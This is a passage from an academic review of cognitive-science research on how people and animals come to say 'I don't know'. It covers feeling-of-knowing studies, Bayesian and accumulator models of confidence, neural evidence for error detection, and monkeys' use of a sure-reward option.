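These results make it unlikely that people look directly into their memories to see whether the answer is there, since a familiar cue would not mislead someone who could do that. But the results don't show which of the two readings is right, because familiarity can also lead a person to make a mistaken judgement about herself.

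In a study by Singer and Tiede (2008), which Ackerman reviews, people first judged whether they had ever known an answer, and "yes" and "no" took about the same time. If people said "no" only because no "yes" had come to mind, "no" would normally have been slower. So unfamiliarity seems to be a separate signal, though a short and variable deadline could also make the two times similar. People who said "yes" also searched longer before giving up. They made the judgement before searching, so the long search can't have caused it. This supports the monitoring hypothesis, unless something else caused both the judgement and the long search.

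### What comes to mind

In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart proposed that people have a monitor that can detect whether an answer is in memory before they retrieve it. Koriat (1995), in *Our knowledge of our own knowledge*, compares this to a computer that checks its directory and reports "file not found" without opening any files. If people had such a directory, their reports of ignorance would depend on an internal record of what they know, which would give the representation hypothesis at least some support.

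Koriat (1993) rejects the monitor and proposes an accessibility account, in which the feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to retrieve the answer. The attempt brings up fragments, associations and related facts, and the feeling is stronger when more of them come to mind and when they come more easily. A person can't tell directly which fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too. For example, Koriat once struggled for a day to recall the author of a book. The letters W, N and S kept coming to mind, and he felt sure he knew the name. The author turned out to be McKellar, and the letters belonged to another name, Wason.

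He tested the account by having people memorise strings of four letters, such as BLMD. After 18 seconds of another task, they reported as many letters as they could, rated their feeling of knowing, and then tried to recognise the string among others. In the grouped data, the feeling of knowing rose with the number of correct letters reported (a correlation of 0.83) and almost as strongly with the number of wrong letters (0.76). Recognition rose with correct letters (0.61) and fell with wrong ones (−0.52). The feeling still predicted recognition fairly well (0.55), because about 90% of the reported letters were correct.

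The number of letters a person reported, right or wrong, predicted recognition as well as the person's own ratings did, at 0.58. This favours the first-order hypothesis, since the feeling is based on the same letters the person would use to answer. But Koriat describes the feeling as an inference from one attempt at retrieval to later ones, so if nothing comes to mind now, the person feels that nothing will. The monitoring hypothesis describes this kind of feeling about how a search will go, so his account counts against the directory but not against monitoring.

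The model has some difficulty with one of his own examples. He says that if we are asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, we can answer "I have no idea" without searching. But Woody Allen is a familiar name that brings a lot to mind, including films, glasses and New York. Both the familiarity and the amount of accessible material should produce a strong feeling of knowing and a slow reply. The same goes for the question about Margaret Thatcher's toothbrush.

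Something must therefore determine which material is relevant. People may search for the combination, a phone number that belongs to these parents, and may find nothing even though its parts bring up a lot. That would be a first-order explanation. Or people may rely on a general belief about themselves, that they don't know the phone numbers of strangers' parents. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations, but such a belief plainly matters in another kind of reply.

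### "I would remember that"

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was certain he had not. When asked how he knew, he laughed and said, "It's not something that one would forget." He had no memory of it happening and believed he would remember it if it had, so he concluded that it hadn't.

The strength of this inference depends on how likely he would be to remember. Let p be the probability that an event happened, judged before he searches his memory, and r the probability that he would remember it if it had. If he never remembers things that didn't happen, then

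P(happened | no memory) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.98, the result is about 2%, and he can say "no". With r = 0.3, it is 41%, so he has learned very little from failing to remember. For Thatcher's toothbrush, r is close to zero, since few people would have heard about it either way, and the sensible reply is "I don't know". The same empty search can lead to "no" or "I don't know" depending on r, which is a fact about the man's memory.

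Gentner and Collins tested whether people reason this way by asking 14 students to rate how likely it was that other people had had certain experiences, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students judged whether she had seen a robin. In another version, she didn't remember ever seeing one. Across ten such scenarios, the average rating was 1.26 without information about memory and −0.78 when the person did not remember. The drop was larger for memorable things, such as a robin, than for less memorable ones, such as a wren. It also depended on expertise. When the person did not remember, the average rating was −0.10 for novices and −1.46 for experts.

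A defender of first-order accounts would want to replace the premise about memory with a simpler rule. The rule "if you find nothing, say no" fails because it gives the wrong reply about the toothbrush. A better rule is to count related facts, so that someone who recalls many birds but no robin says "no", and someone who recalls hardly any birds says "I don't know". Gentner and Collins's second experiment ruled out a version of this rule in which people judge their expertise by how many similar items they can retrieve.

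A third rule would use the importance of the event. A person could learn from experience that a striking possibility is usually false if nothing in memory matches it. The lack of a match could then trigger "no" without any thought about remembering. Such a rule could explain why, in a study Gentner and Collins cite, people rejected new words more confidently when the words were memorable.

It does not explain how the students judged the niece. They were not searching their own memories for her robin, so they had no mismatch to react to. They read that she knew a lot about birds and concluded that her failure to remember meant more. That conclusion required some general belief about what people remember. The scenarios did prompt students to use such a belief, since they mentioned memory and asked whether the person might have forgotten. Each student also saw several versions of the same scenario,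 which may have drawn attention to the differences between versions despite the filler items.

So people have the premise and can reason with it when a problem prompts them to. It is less clear whether the man used it before he answered. He was already certain when the question of how he knew came up, and he may have worked out his reason afterwards. If he did use the premise, he also represented his own lack of a memory, which is close to representing ignorance. But he said "no" because he took the missing memory as evidence about the world.

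### Answers that people keep back

Many people who say "I don't know" have an answer in mind. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith described in 1996 how people decide to withhold one. Beaman, Hanczakowski and Jones (2014) set out the steps in *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*. The person retrieves her best candidate, judges how confident she is in it, and compares that confidence with a criterion. She gives the answer if her confidence is above the criterion and says "don't know" if it is below.

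Koriat and Goldsmith changed the criterion by changing the payoffs. People gained one point for each right answer and lost either one or ten points for each wrong one. Ackerman reports that they withheld 39% of their answers with the smaller penalty and 45% with the larger. To get the most points, someone should have answered whenever her chance of being right was above 50% with the smaller penalty, and above 10/11, or about 91%, with the larger. The shift looks small for such a large change in the penalty, perhaps because few answers had a confidence between those two values.

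An accumulator with a deadline can do much of this as well. A larger penalty would move the boundaries apart, so more trials would reach the deadline. The model also allows for a candidate answer, because someone who has reached neither boundary when time runs out usually has a balance that leans one way. If they have any real evidence, a forced guess will be right more often than chance. In Ackerman's experiments with verbal analogies, people chose one of four options before deciding whether to submit it. The answers they withdrew were right 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the group, while guessing would give 25%.

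The theories differ over what happens when time runs out. In the deadline model, the person says "I don't know". In Ackerman's model, the person submits their best candidate answer. They also submit an answer as soon as their confidence is high enough, and say "I don't know" whenever their confidence falls below a fixed floor, early or late. If Ackerman's model is right, early and late "don't know" responses should come with the same low confidence. In the nine groups that could opt out, the average correlation between response time and confidence on withdrawn answers was between −0.11 and 0.10, so confidence hardly changed with time.

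The small correlations support a constant floor, but less firmly than they appear to. In the analogy tasks, people in most groups withdrew only about four answers each, and the correlations for individuals varied widely. The general-knowledge task gives better evidence, because people in the group that could opt out only by saying "I don't know" withdrew about 13 answers each. Ackerman also measures the floor by the average confidence of withdrawn answers, and that average must lie below the floor.

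None of this shows whether the confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer or simply from the strength of the evidence for it. Beaman and colleagues leave open whether people assign it consciously. In their experiment, background noise made 42 students less confident, worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and more inclined to say "don't know". They gave fewer correct answers as a result, because some of the extra "don't know" responses replaced answers that would have been right.

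Most people apparently feel that a question calls for an answer, and the payoffs leave this out too. In one of Ackerman's conditions, people started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for each wrong answer they submitted, while right answers earned nothing. The best policy was to say "I don't know" every time, but only one of 63 people did so, and on average they said it on 23% of trials.

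Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) propose in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* that people look for an answer that is both likely enough to be right and precise enough to be worth giving. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* came out could safely say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", but hardly anyone would, because the answer is useless. People who know too little can't satisfy both demands. They often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified when they had to answer, but tended to say "don't know" to escape the conflict when that was allowed.

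In such cases "I don't know" means something like *I have nothing useful to tell you*. The speaker knows something, since she can place the film within 90 years. She also has to consider what her listener wants, which she couldn't work out from accumulated evidence about the film. But to follow her rule she needs only a likelihood and a standard of usefulness, not the thought that she lacks knowledge.

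### Uncertainty and unawareness

If "don't know" is the middle of a single scale between "true" and "false", it should be about as unstable as the other responses. The scale then has two thresholds, and random variation at either one can change a person's response from one occasion to the next. Hampton and colleagues tested this by having 32 students judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half of the students could choose only "true" or "false". The others could say that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not sure either way.

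The third option made people more consistent on general knowledge. Adjusted for the number of options, consistency was 90% with three options and 82% with two. For statements about categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit, it was 81% with three and 82% with two. Statements about the students' own lives showed no gain either.

The two-stage model can explain this difference. A person who finds nothing relevant to an obscure fact this week will probably find nothing next week, so she says "not sure" both times. But she knows a lot about olives and has to weigh it again each time she hears the question, so her answer may change. A single scale could also produce the difference if facts for which a person has no evidence cluster in the middle, far from both thresholds. An accumulator with no drift and wide boundaries behaves in much this way, so a first-order process can produce stable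 "not sure" answers. The experiment had only 16 people in each group, and Hampton and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose comparable statements from different kinds of knowledge.

Egré and Bonnay (2012), in *Metacognitive perspectives on unawareness and uncertainty*, distinguish two sources of ignorance and relate them to Glucksberg and McCloskey's two stages. A person is uncertain when her evidence doesn't settle which answer is correct. She is unaware when she doesn't know what the answer might be, because she lacks the concepts needed to state it. The examples don't consistently pair uncertainty with slow replies and unawareness with fast ones.

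| Question | What the person has | Likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? | Both answers in view, some evidence | Slow "I don't know" |
| Does Margaret Thatcher use an electric toothbrush? | Both answers in view, no evidence | Quick "I don't know" |
| What is this stranger's telephone number? | The form of an answer, no candidate | Quick "I don't know" |
| Is an okapi a ruminant? (asked of someone who knows neither word) | No grasp of what the question means | Quick "I don't know" |
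| Have you ever shaken hands with Nixon? | Both answers in view, no memory, and a belief that there would be one | "No" |

The person understands the question about the toothbrush, so she is uncertain, but she replies quickly because she has no evidence to weigh. The telephone number is an intermediate case. She knows what telephone numbers look like and could list millions of possible ones, but none comes to mind as a candidate.

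The okapi example is the only clear case of unawareness, and it is a problem for a strict version of the representation hypothesis. Someone who lacks the concepts of okapi and ruminant can't think *I do not know whether okapis are ruminants*. She can represent at most that she doesn't know what the words mean, or that she can't answer the question, whatever it is. Yet she can still say "I don't know" at once, and the unfamiliar words might be enough to prompt that answer.

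## Testing whether confidence has a source of its own

Someone who withholds an answer because she isn't sure of it may get her doubt from the evidence that produced the answer or from a separate evaluation of the answer. Psychologists have precise models of both possibilities, mostly for tasks in which people pick one of two answers and then say how sure they are.

### Reading confidence off the decision

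In the simplest model, a single impression determines both a person's answer and her confidence in it. Suppose a woman judges whether a striped patch tilts left or right, and says "right" whenever her internal reading of the tilt is above zero. The distance of that reading from zero can also serve as her confidence, so she is surer with a reading of eight degrees than with one of half a degree.

Confidence can't be read from the final balance of an accumulator with fixed boundaries, because that balance is always the same. One solution is a race in which each answer has its own total and the first total to reach a threshold wins. If a candidate needs ten votes to win, the final count may be 10–3 or 10–9, and the margin can serve as confidence. In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) object that such a race is a poor way to decide. With two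 options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and under common assumptions the best policy is to track the difference in a single accumulator. The researchers look for another reason that confidence varies.

Their main candidate is time. A person who takes three seconds to reach the boundary has collected evidence slowly, which suggests that the question is hard and that the evidence is a less reliable guide. They therefore propose that confidence follows the quantity

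X / (1 − γ + γt)

where X is the accumulated evidence for the chosen answer, t is the time spent accumulating it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, time makes no difference. If γ = 1, the quantity is X/t, the average rate at which evidence came in.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, as Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung (2023), in *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, show. Suppose the drift differs from question to question, with a mean of +v₀ when "yes" is correct, a mean of −v₀ when "no" is correct, and a variance of σᵥ² in both cases. After time t, the total has a mean of v₀t or −v₀t and a variance of s²t + σᵥ²t². Comparing how probable a total of X is in the two cases gives

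ln[P(right) / P(wrong)] = 2v₀X / (s² + σᵥ²t)

This is a constant times the quantity above, with γ = σᵥ² / (s² + σᵥ²), so time matters more when questions vary a lot in difficulty. If v₀, s and σᵥ are all 1 and the boundary is at 1, answers that take half a second are right 79% of the time, those that take one second 73%, and those that take three seconds 62%. If all questions were equally hard (σᵥ = 0), accuracy would be 88% however long the answer took. A person could learn from experience how often quick and slow answers turn out to be right, without doing this algebra.

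Calder-Travis and colleagues tested their models on 48 people, who watched two patches of dots and judged which had more dots on average. The number of dots changed 20 times a second. In some blocks people answered when they were ready, and in others they had to wait until the dots disappeared. Afterwards they took as long as they liked to report their confidence.

If people who answer in their own time decide once the evidence reaches a boundary, the dots they saw before deciding should affect their confidence only through the time they took, because the total evidence at the boundary is always the same. Dots shown just before the key press come too late to affect the choice, because the brain needs a moment to process them and move the finger, but they can still affect the confidence report. When people have to wait for the dots to disappear, they don't need a boundary, so the early dots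 should affect confidence much more. The data agreed with these predictions and with two less surprising ones about time.

The researchers then fitted ten versions of the model to more than 30,000 confidence reports. The results favoured versions in which confidence reflected the accumulated evidence discounted by time, though the size of the discount was not quite right for the task. Calder-Travis and colleagues conclude that a single accumulator is enough to explain confidence.

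A single accumulator does seem to be enough for this task. But all ten versions had only one, so comparing them could not have supported a separate source of confidence. The case against a second accumulator is theoretical. It would use extra energy, and a person with two noisy totals could decide better by averaging them. That is a good reason to try the simpler model first, but brains may not be so economical.

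### Less confidence in easy mistakes

In these models, confidence is the probability that the chosen answer is correct, given the person's evidence. Theorists call this statistical decision confidence. It has a consequence that can look like self-knowledge.

Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions by consulting three clues and going with the majority. On easy questions each clue points to the right answer 90% of the time, on medium questions 70%, and on hopeless questions 50%. The three kinds are equally common, and she can't tell them apart. She is right 89% of the time when all three clues agree and 64% of the time when they split two to one. If she is well calibrated, she will report those percentages as her confidence.

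| Reliability of each clue | Right answers | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 97% | 83% | 65% |

As the evidence improves, she becomes more confident in her right answers and less confident in her wrong ones. On a graph, the two lines start together and spread apart, a pattern known as the folded X. Her confidence in errors falls because nearly all her mistakes on easy questions follow a split, where two clues are misleading and the third is not. That happens 27 times in a thousand easy questions, while all three clues are misleading only once.

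Her confidence depends only on the clues she used to choose her answer, and it never drops below 64%, so it does not show that she senses her easy mistakes. Fleming and Daw show that a pure readout, a model with further evidence after the choice and a model with a separate evaluation all produce the folded X, so finding this pattern does not tell us which model is right.

The pattern also depends on when people give their ratings. Calder-Travis and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that seemed to conflict. In one, people rated their confidence after deciding, and were less confident in their errors on easier displays. In the other, they decided and rated in a single response, and were more confident in their errors on easier displays. A single accumulator can explain both results. At the moment of choice, the accumulated evidence is at the boundary and only the time taken varies. Errors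 tend to come sooner on easy displays, so the time taken reduces confidence less. If people rate later, the evidence from the last dots has also been added, and it weighs against the error more strongly on easy displays.

### Evaluating one's own answer like someone else's

Fleming and Daw introduce their second-order model with an example involving two people. One, the actor, sees a stimulus and answers. The second person sees the same stimulus and the actor's answer, and says how likely the actor is to be right. She relies on her own view of the stimulus, what she knows about how reliable they both are, and how often their impressions agree. Fleming and Daw propose that a single person can evaluate her own answers in the same way.

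In the model, the truth d is either −1 ("left") or +1 ("right"). An acting signal and an evaluating signal both vary around d, with noise σ_act and σ_conf and a correlation ρ between them. The sign of the acting signal determines the answer a. To evaluate the answer, the person works out

P(d | evaluating signal, a) ∝ P(d | evaluating signal) × P(a | evaluating signal, d)

Her confidence is this probability when d equals her own answer. The first factor is what the evaluating signal indicates about the stimulus. The second is how likely she would have been to give this answer if d were correct, so her answer counts as evidence.

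In a simpler version, each signal is a hint, "left" or "right". The acting hint is correct 80% of the time and the evaluating hint 90%, with independent errors. If the hints agree, her confidence in her answer should be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. If they disagree, it should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Without an evaluating hint, it would be 80%, because she knows how often her answers are right.

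At 31%, she thinks she has probably made a mistake. With these numbers she would catch 90% of her errors and wrongly suspect 10% of her right answers. A pure readout at the moment of choice can't catch errors this way, because its confidence never falls below one half. The more closely the two hints are correlated, the closer she is to a pure readout. If the evaluating hint copied the acting hint on half the trials, she would catch only 45% of her errors, and if it always copied it, she would catch none. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, too, people catch most errors when the evaluating signal is precise and only weakly correlated with the acting signal.

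Their model also predicts, unlike the simpler ones, that giving an answer changes a person's confidence. She can't consult the acting signal directly, but she can learn something about it from her answer. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by other researchers, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when people gave them after deciding rather than before. The later ratings were also lower overall, as the model predicts, but this difference was not statistically reliable. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports similarly mixed results. In both experiments, people judged their performance more accurately when they had information about their own action, but their overall confidence fell in only one.

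People who rate their answer after giving it have also had longer to think about it, which could explain why they judge it more accurately. Extra thinking would not lower the average confidence of a well-calibrated person, but the drop in confidence is the less consistent of the two results. Extra time is a harder way to explain another experiment described by Fleming and Daw, in which researchers applied a magnetic pulse to a part of the brain that prepares movements. The pulse lowered confidence in correct answers when it conflicted with the person's response and raised confidence when it matched, but accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that signals about the action affect confidence.

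Even a person with a single accumulator could benefit from such signals. If accumulated evidence fades with time, as Fleming and Daw point out, her answer is a partial record of evidence she no longer has. Taking the answer into account would then help her judge how likely it is to be right. So showing that people have only one accumulator would not rule out a separate evaluation.

### Evidence that arrives after the answer

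A defender of first-order accounts can say, as Rabbitt did, that people detect their errors because evidence keeps arriving after they answer. The man in the worked example who has some evidence about the Danube and the Rhine has v = 2, s = 1 and boundaries at ±1. If noise carries his total to −1, he wrongly says "no". If evidence then keeps arriving at the same rate, his total rises by an average of 2 per second. After half a second its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 0.71, so there is an even chance that it now favours "yes".

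He would therefore notice 16% of his errors within a quarter of a second, 50% within half a second and 84% within a second. After a correct answer, the total starts at +1 and moves further from 0, so at each of these times he would wrongly suspect fewer than one in 400 of his right answers. He can detect his errors this way without a second source of evidence. This also answers a question that the example with two hints leaves open. A person with a better signal may not use it to choose her answer because it comes too late.

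In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (2015), Murphy, Robertson and colleagues looked for this continued accumulation in the brain. Their 28 participants watched a series of colour words and had to press a button if a word's meaning differed from the colour of its letters, but hold back if the two matched or the word was a repeat. If they noticed that they had pressed by mistake, they had to press a second button. They failed to hold back on 43% of the trials that required it, and reported 68% of these mistakes.

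The researchers recorded a voltage over the top and back of the head that builds up while people make a decision. It reached a fixed level just before the first press. When people went on to report a mistake, the voltage rose again to a fixed level just before the second press, and it rose faster when the report came sooner. The typical report came more than half a second after the word had disappeared. People were evidently still accumulating some kind of evidence when they had nothing left to look at.

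But while the voltage before the first press rose whether the evidence favoured pressing or holding back, afterwards it rose only if the person was about to report a mistake. If the original accumulation had simply continued, the voltage should also have risen after correct presses. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people were selectively accumulating evidence that they had been wrong. Some of the input to this process seemed to come from the medial frontal cortex, an area that responds to conflict between possible actions. When a rhythm over this area was stronger, the voltage built up faster and people reported their mistakes sooner.

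Murphy and colleagues modelled these reports with an accumulator that had one boundary and a deadline. If the evidence of a mistake reaches the boundary before the deadline, the person reports the mistake. Otherwise, it goes unnoticed. The first-order account of "I don't know" uses the same mechanism, but here the evidence concerns the person's own response, so an accumulator can be part of a second-order account. The input can still be interpreted as first-order, because conflict between "press" and "hold back" is a by-product of making the choice. Murphy and colleagues also allow that the evidence might come mainly from a brief visual memory of the word, with the frontal signal only adjusting how people use it.

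A newer study from the same laboratory, *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports* (2026), supports a single process for both choices and confidence. Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues had 14 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots stayed on the screen after the choice, and people then chose one of six responses from "certain left" to "certain right", within 0.7 seconds in some blocks and within three seconds in others.

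Grogan and colleagues compared four models. In two of them, the accumulation of evidence behind the choice continued until the confidence report. In the other two, a separate process began from a starting point that did not depend on the evidence at the time of the choice. Each kind had one version that stopped after a certain time and another that stopped at boundaries, which could move inward. The models with boundaries fitted the behaviour much better than the timed ones, by 28.5 points on a score that penalises extra parameters. Models with two processes fitted three points better than models with one, which is nearly a tie.

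The recordings did distinguish the two models. On trials where people later reported more certainty, the voltage was already higher about half a second before the choice. The model with one process reproduced this. Its boundaries for the choice also moved inward over time, so quick choices rested on more evidence than slow ones, and this difference carried over into the confidence report. The model with a separate process for confidence showed almost no such effect.

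This is some evidence for a single process, but it is limited. Both models predicted a higher voltage when people had more time to report their confidence, and the recordings showed the opposite. The model with a distinct process did slightly better on one comparison, the voltage around the time of choices that people later reversed. The study is a preprint that Grogan and colleagues have not yet revised. In its published assessment, the journal calls the support for a single process weaker than the support for boundaries, because the comparison with the recordings was qualitative and the alternatives covered a narrow range. Fleming and Daw's model, for instance, has two signals that can be strongly correlated, and a version of it might well have shown the early difference too.

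The two studies also differ on what happens after the choice. Murphy and colleagues found a rise in voltage specific to mistakes, while in the newer study the voltage was higher whenever people were certain, whether or not they stood by their first answer. This may be because people in the earlier study reported only their mistakes, while those in the later one reported which direction was right and how sure they were. Perhaps people accumulate evidence for whatever they have to report next. If so, neither result would show how confidence works in general.

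Other studies have looked for changes in confidence that leave performance intact. Fleming and Daw review one in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex altered people's confidence but not their accuracy. In another, patients with damage at the front of the brain judged shapes or patterns as well as other people but had less insight into how well they were doing. These results show that confidence depends on something the choice doesn't, but that need not be separate evidence, because stimulation or damage could also disrupt a process that computes confidence from the same accumulator as the choice.

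### What meta-d′ can separate

Someone who finds a task easy will usually also find it easier to spot her mistakes, so researchers comparing people's insight into their own answers have to allow for how good the answers are. A standard measure of task performance is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average internal signals for the two kinds of stimulus, divided by the noise. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a matching measure for confidence, called meta-d′. It is the d′ a person would need for her confidence ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as they actually do, if those ratings used all the information in her internal signal.

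If a person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, her confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half her signal. Her M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the choices. The measure also separates insight from a general tendency to give high or low ratings, which is useful because some people say they are sure of nearly everything.

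A ratio above 1 means the ratings contain information the choices did not use. Fleming and Daw say they see such ratios routinely. Unless these ratios are artefacts of estimation, they are evidence against a pure readout at the moment of choice, but both continued accumulation and a separate evaluating signal can produce them. A ratio below 1 is also ambiguous in Fleming and Daw's model, since it can come from a noisy evaluating signal or one that follows the acting signal too closely.

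The ratio also depends on how cautious people are. Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, asked 32 people to judge the direction of moving dots, quickly in some blocks and accurately in others. The average M-ratio was 0.74 when they hurried and 0.51 when they took care. Hurrying seems unlikely to have given them better insight. In the model with continued accumulation, a lower boundary produces more premature errors, and these are easier to notice. In the two-rivers example, moving the boundaries from ±1 to ±0.5 raises the share of errors that the man notices within half a second from 50% to 76%, though his later evidence is no better.

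As an alternative, Desender and colleagues divide the drift after the choice by the drift before it. This ratio did not differ reliably between the two sets of instructions. It is a better measure of insight if a single accumulator keeps running after the choice, but using it means assuming that confidence works this way, so it can't test that assumption.

In *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris use a different model, in which confidence depends on the distance between the internal reading and the dividing line, divided by the person's estimate of how noisy the reading is. Yeung and Summerfield had already suggested that people are sensitive to the reliability of evidence as well as its strength. In data from 19 people who classified tilted patterns of varying contrast, the model fitted everyone's ratings better than one based on distance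 alone. Boundy-Singer and colleagues measure insight by how uncertain a person is about her own noise, and find that this measure depends less on how well she does the task than older measures do.

A person could base an estimate of her own noise on how faint the pattern looks, which wouldn't require self-knowledge. So, as with the ratings of control in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, a link between noise and confidence doesn't by itself show that she is estimating the noise in her own senses.

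### What a second signal is about

If future experiments established beyond doubt that a separate evaluating signal exists, that would support a second-order account of confidence, but it would explain less about "I don't know" than one might expect. If the man says that the Rhine is longer and a moment later has only 5% confidence in that answer, he will say "no, the Danube" rather than "I don't know". On a question with two possible answers, ignorance corresponds to a confidence of about one half, which a pure readout can produce. The ability to detect errors is the best evidence against a pure readout, but it involves levels of confidence at which a person has a good idea of the answer.

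A confidence of one half might still lead him to say "I don't know", and it might come from a separate evaluation. But that evaluation would produce a probability that a particular answer is correct, which is not the same as the thought *I do not know which river is longer*. For example, a quiz contestant who guesses "the Danube" and hears that she is right can be certain that her answer was correct and still admit that she didn't know it.

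## Testing animals and young children

The quiz contestant can admit that she guessed because she understands the difference between knowing something and merely getting it right. Monkeys, rats and infants may not understand it. If they don't, but still hold back when their evidence is poor, then holding back doesn't require a concept of knowledge. That wouldn't settle whether saying "I don't know" requires one, since a monkey that declines a trial hasn't said it. Toddlers say it from about the age of two, so they offer a more direct test.

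### Declining a hard trial

In many uncertainty-response tasks, the stimuli lie on a single scale. For example, a macaque might see a box of dots and have to classify it as sparse or dense, or choose an escape response that ends the trial without a penalty. Macaques use the escape response mostly for boxes near the dividing line, where they would otherwise make the most mistakes. They may be responding to their own uncertainty, but the standard rival explanation is that they have learned three responses to three kinds of box. They are rewarded for one response to sparse boxes and another to dense boxes. Either of these responses often brings a penalty when the box is middling, so ordinary learning from reward could teach them to escape.

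If an animal responds to its impression of the stimulus, the rival explanation can also account for it doing better on trials it chooses to answer than on trials it has to answer, even when the stimulus is the same. Suppose the impression is the true position on the scale plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, 0 divides the two classes, and the animal escapes whenever its impression falls between −0.5 and +0.5. It will escape on 38% of trials with a stimulus at 0, 24% with a stimulus at 1, and 6% with a stimulus at 2.

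For the stimulus at 1, the animal would be right 84% of the time if it had to answer. When it can escape, it is right on 91% of the trials it answers. Escaping removes 58% of its mistakes and only 18% of its right answers, because most of the mistakes come from impressions just below 0. So a learned response to impressions near 0 makes the animal look like a good judge of its own accuracy.

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, found the same pattern in two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for up to 0.9 seconds and, after a delay, looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A right answer earned a drink, while a wrong one earned nothing and was followed by a short wait. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at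 it earned a sure reward, about 80% as large as the reward for a right answer. If we ignore the wait, a monkey should take the sure reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 80%.

In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, monkeys judged which of two directions a field of dots was moving in, and on some trials they could choose a smaller but certain reward instead. They chose the certain reward more often when the motion was weaker or briefer. When they turned it down, they judged the direction correctly more often than on trials where it wasn't offered, at almost every level of difficulty. This was true even of trials that repeated exactly the same dots. Kiani and Shadlen conclude that the monkeys relied on a sense of uncertainty on each trial and not on the difficulty of the stimulus. The result rules out a habit tied to particular displays, but the monkeys could still have been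 responding to an impression of motion that fell between the two directions.

The monkeys' use of the sure reward was also far from perfect. When their accuracy was at chance, they took it only about 60% of the time, as Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2017) note in *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task*. On those trials, they earned about 0.68 of a full reward on average, when always taking the sure reward would have earned them 0.8. But a monkey can't always tell that it is guessing, because noise sometimes produces a strong impression of motion where there is hardly any.

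Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex. These neurons fire faster as evidence builds up for an eye movement to a particular place. The firing rate was high before the monkey chose the target in that place and low before it chose the opposite target. The rate was in between before the monkey took the sure reward, even though it didn't yet know whether the sure target would appear. The rates varied too little from trial to trial for this intermediate average to come from a mixture of high and low rates. Even when the dots were identical, random fluctuations in firing helped predict whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

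Kiani and Shadlen propose that a single decision variable, together with the time taken, determines both the choice and the certainty, so theirs is a readout model of confidence. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen discuss a causal test of this idea in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*. Researchers electrically stimulated neurons that respond to motion in one direction. This changed both the monkeys' choices and their use of the sure reward, much as a real change in the motion would have. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that neurons in the same parietal area carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey reports it.

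A system can also learn to represent its choice and its confidence with the same decision variable, without any instruction about confidence. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial network that did this while learning from rewards to judge stimuli or to opt out for a small sure reward.

### The sure reward as a third choice

Insabato and colleagues treat the sure target as one more answer. Their simulated network has 1,000 neurons, including a group for "left", a group for "right" and a group for "sure", and the groups compete by inhibiting one another. The moving dots drive the "left" and "right" groups. The "sure" group receives only a constant input, which starts when the sure target appears and carries no information about the dots. If "left" or "right" is already firing strongly by then, it suppresses "sure". If neither has pulled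 ahead, "sure" often wins.

A third accumulator with a constant input acts as a deadline if it races independently against the others. In this network, inhibition makes the third group sensitive to weak evidence, even though it receives no evidence directly.

Insabato and colleagues tuned the network to match how accurate the monkeys were on trials without a sure target and how often they took the sure reward. Without further tuning, the network was also more accurate when it turned the sure target down, and its "left" and "right" groups fired at intermediate rates before a "sure" choice. It also produced a version of the folded X. The match to the monkeys is only qualitative, and it is good only within a certain range of input strengths.

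Fetsch and colleagues had earlier given two reasons to think the monkeys were not making a three-way choice. The monkeys couldn't predict the offer while they watched the dots, so they had to decide on a direction every time. In control experiments, neurons that responded to the place where the sure target would appear also stayed at their resting rate while the monkeys watched the dots and waited. If three options had been competing from the start, those neurons should have become more active when the motion was weak.

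This is a good argument against a contest that begins when the dots appear. But the "sure" group in the network is also almost silent until its target appears, so the recordings are compatible with a contest that it joins only then. Insabato and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to record from the "left" and "right" groups at once. In their network, the probability of a "sure" choice depends mainly on how strongly the leading group is firing, whereas in a rival model it depends on the difference between the two groups.

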